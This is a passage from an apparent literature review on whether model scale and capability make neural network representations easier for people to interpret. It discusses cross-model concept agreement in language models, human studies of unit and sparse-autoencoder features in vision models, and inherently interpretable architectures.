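Language models all learn from the same type of data, which removes the problem of missing information. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) studied how context changes a word's representation in 23 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers gave each model a neutral prompt, such as "Thinking of the following concept: owl", then one that drew attention to a particular aspect, such as the owl's category or appearance. The change in the word's activation between the two prompts is a vector, and the researchers compared the similarities between these vectors across models.

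Hu and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 32B, the model with the best score on the general knowledge test MMLU, as the reference. Among the 16 other models with MMLU scores, agreement with the reference correlated at 0.78 with MMLU score but only 0.31 with the number of parameters, and the second correlation was not statistically significant. By another measure, based on the main directions of change, the correlations were 0.81 with MMLU score and 0.67 with the number of parameters. The version of CKA they used corrects for chance, so width is unlikely to explain the result.

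Hu and colleagues acknowledge that better training data could have improved both the test scores and the agreement. Five of the 16 models also belong to the same family as the reference model. Still, Xu and colleagues found something similar for object concepts, with better models resembling Llama 3 70B more closely. Both studies suggest that capability matters more than size, which is also an assumption of Olah's curve. Neither study included models as strong as the best current ones, so they can't show whether agreement continues beyond human level.

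*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) questions whether agreement between models means that they represent the same things, arguing that two models may match because of accidental correlations in their data. For example, models trained on the same internet text could share a category that reflects how people write about animals more than how the animals differ.

### Tests of whether people understand larger models better

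None of these measures involves a person trying to understand a model. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested how well people could understand nine vision models of 6.8 to 89 million parameters. One reason to expect larger models to be easier to understand is that, with more units, a network could give each concept its own unit instead of making one unit respond to several unrelated things. Another is that models trained on more data tend to make decisions more like people's.

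For each unit, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then had to choose which of two new images activated it more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. In one version the example images were photographs, and in another they were images generated to activate the unit. Participants gave more than 130,000 answers on 767 units, and about 76,000 of those answers passed quality checks.

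With photographs, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model. Neither more parameters nor more training images helped, although the training sets ranged from about 1 million to 400 million images. The oldest model, GoogLeNet, did at least as well as the newest ones. GoogLeNet is also called InceptionV1, and Olah cited it as an improvement on AlexNet. If there was an improvement up to that point, it didn't continue in the more accurate models that followed.

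The 80% also overstates how well people understood the units, because the new images were the ones that activated each unit most and least. When slightly less extreme images replaced them for two of the models, accuracy dropped sharply. People could recognise a unit's strongest examples without being able to predict its behaviour more generally.

This is evidence against the rising part of Olah's curve, but it is inconclusive. The largest model is only 13 times the size of the smallest and is tiny compared with current language models. The study also tested single units, while concepts may correspond to directions that combine many units, so a larger model could have clearer concepts without having clearer units.

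The task also had a flaw. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx et al., 2026) repeated it with two of the models but replaced the strongly activating examples with images that revealed almost nothing about the unit. People should then have been guessing, but they chose correctly 60% of the time for ResNet-50 and 54% for ViT-B/32, probably by ruling out the image that looked like the weakly activating examples. ResNet-50 had scored slightly higher in the original study, at 83% against 80%, but ViT-B/32 scored further above its new baseline, by 26 points against 23. Small differences between models in the original study are therefore unreliable, including any small effect of size.

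Colin and colleagues designed two new tasks without this shortcut and used features from sparse autoencoders instead of single units. After seeing examples of a feature, participants either clicked where they expected it to be active in a new image or described it in words. They analysed about 13,400 responses for six vision models. The clicking task is scored so that chance performance gets 50 and the maximum is 100.

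| Model | Location score | Agreement between descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (smaller, trained on labels) | 80.3 | 0.493 |
| ViT-B (larger, trained on labels) | 86 | 0.519 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.433 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 |

All the models except ViT-S are about the same size, so the only comparison by size is between the first two rows. The larger model did better on both measures in the table, but the descriptions matched the images equally well for both models. The larger model's autoencoder also had twice as many features, and dictionary size can change which concepts appear as features, as in absorption. A single pair of models therefore can't separate the effect of model size from that of dictionary size.

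The last four models are general-purpose and were trained without category labels, and people understood their features less well than ViT-B's. A model's performance on other tasks didn't predict how well people understood its features. The researchers chose the features that mattered most for recognising ImageNet categories, which may have favoured the models trained on labels.

People better understood the features of models whose similarities matched people's broad categories, while a match on fine perceptual details made no difference. This result is tentative because it comes from only six models, but it suggests that the upper levels of a model's taxonomy matter more for interpretability than its size does. People's confidence was an unreliable measure of their understanding, since they felt most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest scores in the table.

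There seems to be no comparable test in which people judge the units or features of language models of different sizes. *SAIF* (2025) informally compares features related to following instructions. An autoencoder with about 16,000 features found almost no interpretable ones in Gemma 2 2B, while even the smallest autoencoders worked well for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. But an autoencoder with 65,000 features also worked well for the 2B model, so the smaller one may have missed concepts the model had learned.

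Zimmermann and colleagues concluded that developers will have to train explicitly for interpretability. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) follows that approach by building a module for concepts into the language model itself. Four measures of interpretability improved as training compute increased a thousandfold, and the researchers used the trend to predict results for a model with 8 billion parameters. The results show that a model needn't become harder to interpret as it grows if its design keeps the concepts accessible. Because the measures are automatic and the models were specially designed, the results don't establish that ordinary language models become clearer with scale.

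### Whether agreement between models helps people

Two models can agree on a concept that no person has. For example, both might group molecules by a combination of properties that predicts toxicity but has no name in chemistry. Their neighbour score would be 1, but a chemist might need years to work out what the molecules in each group have in common. This would fit both the Platonic hypothesis and the last part of Olah's curve, since models could converge on reality while moving away from human concepts. Of the three hypotheses, only Wentworth's directly predicts a match with human concepts, but Muttenthaler and colleagues found that larger vision models agreed no better with people's similarity judgements.

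Agreement on neighbours also depends only on distances, so it can't show whether the models represent which of two concepts includes the other. A concept that models share with people can still be hard to read from activations. For example, Gangloff's trained probe detected mathematical relations that the concept vectors missed.

If several models share a concept, researchers who have identified it in one may be able to find it in the others without starting again. Colin and colleagues' tasks could test whether shared concepts are also easier to understand. Researchers could collect features that appear in models of several sizes and features that appear in only one, then have people predict where each is active. If people did equally well on both kinds, convergence between models would be little help in predicting how easy future models will be to understand.
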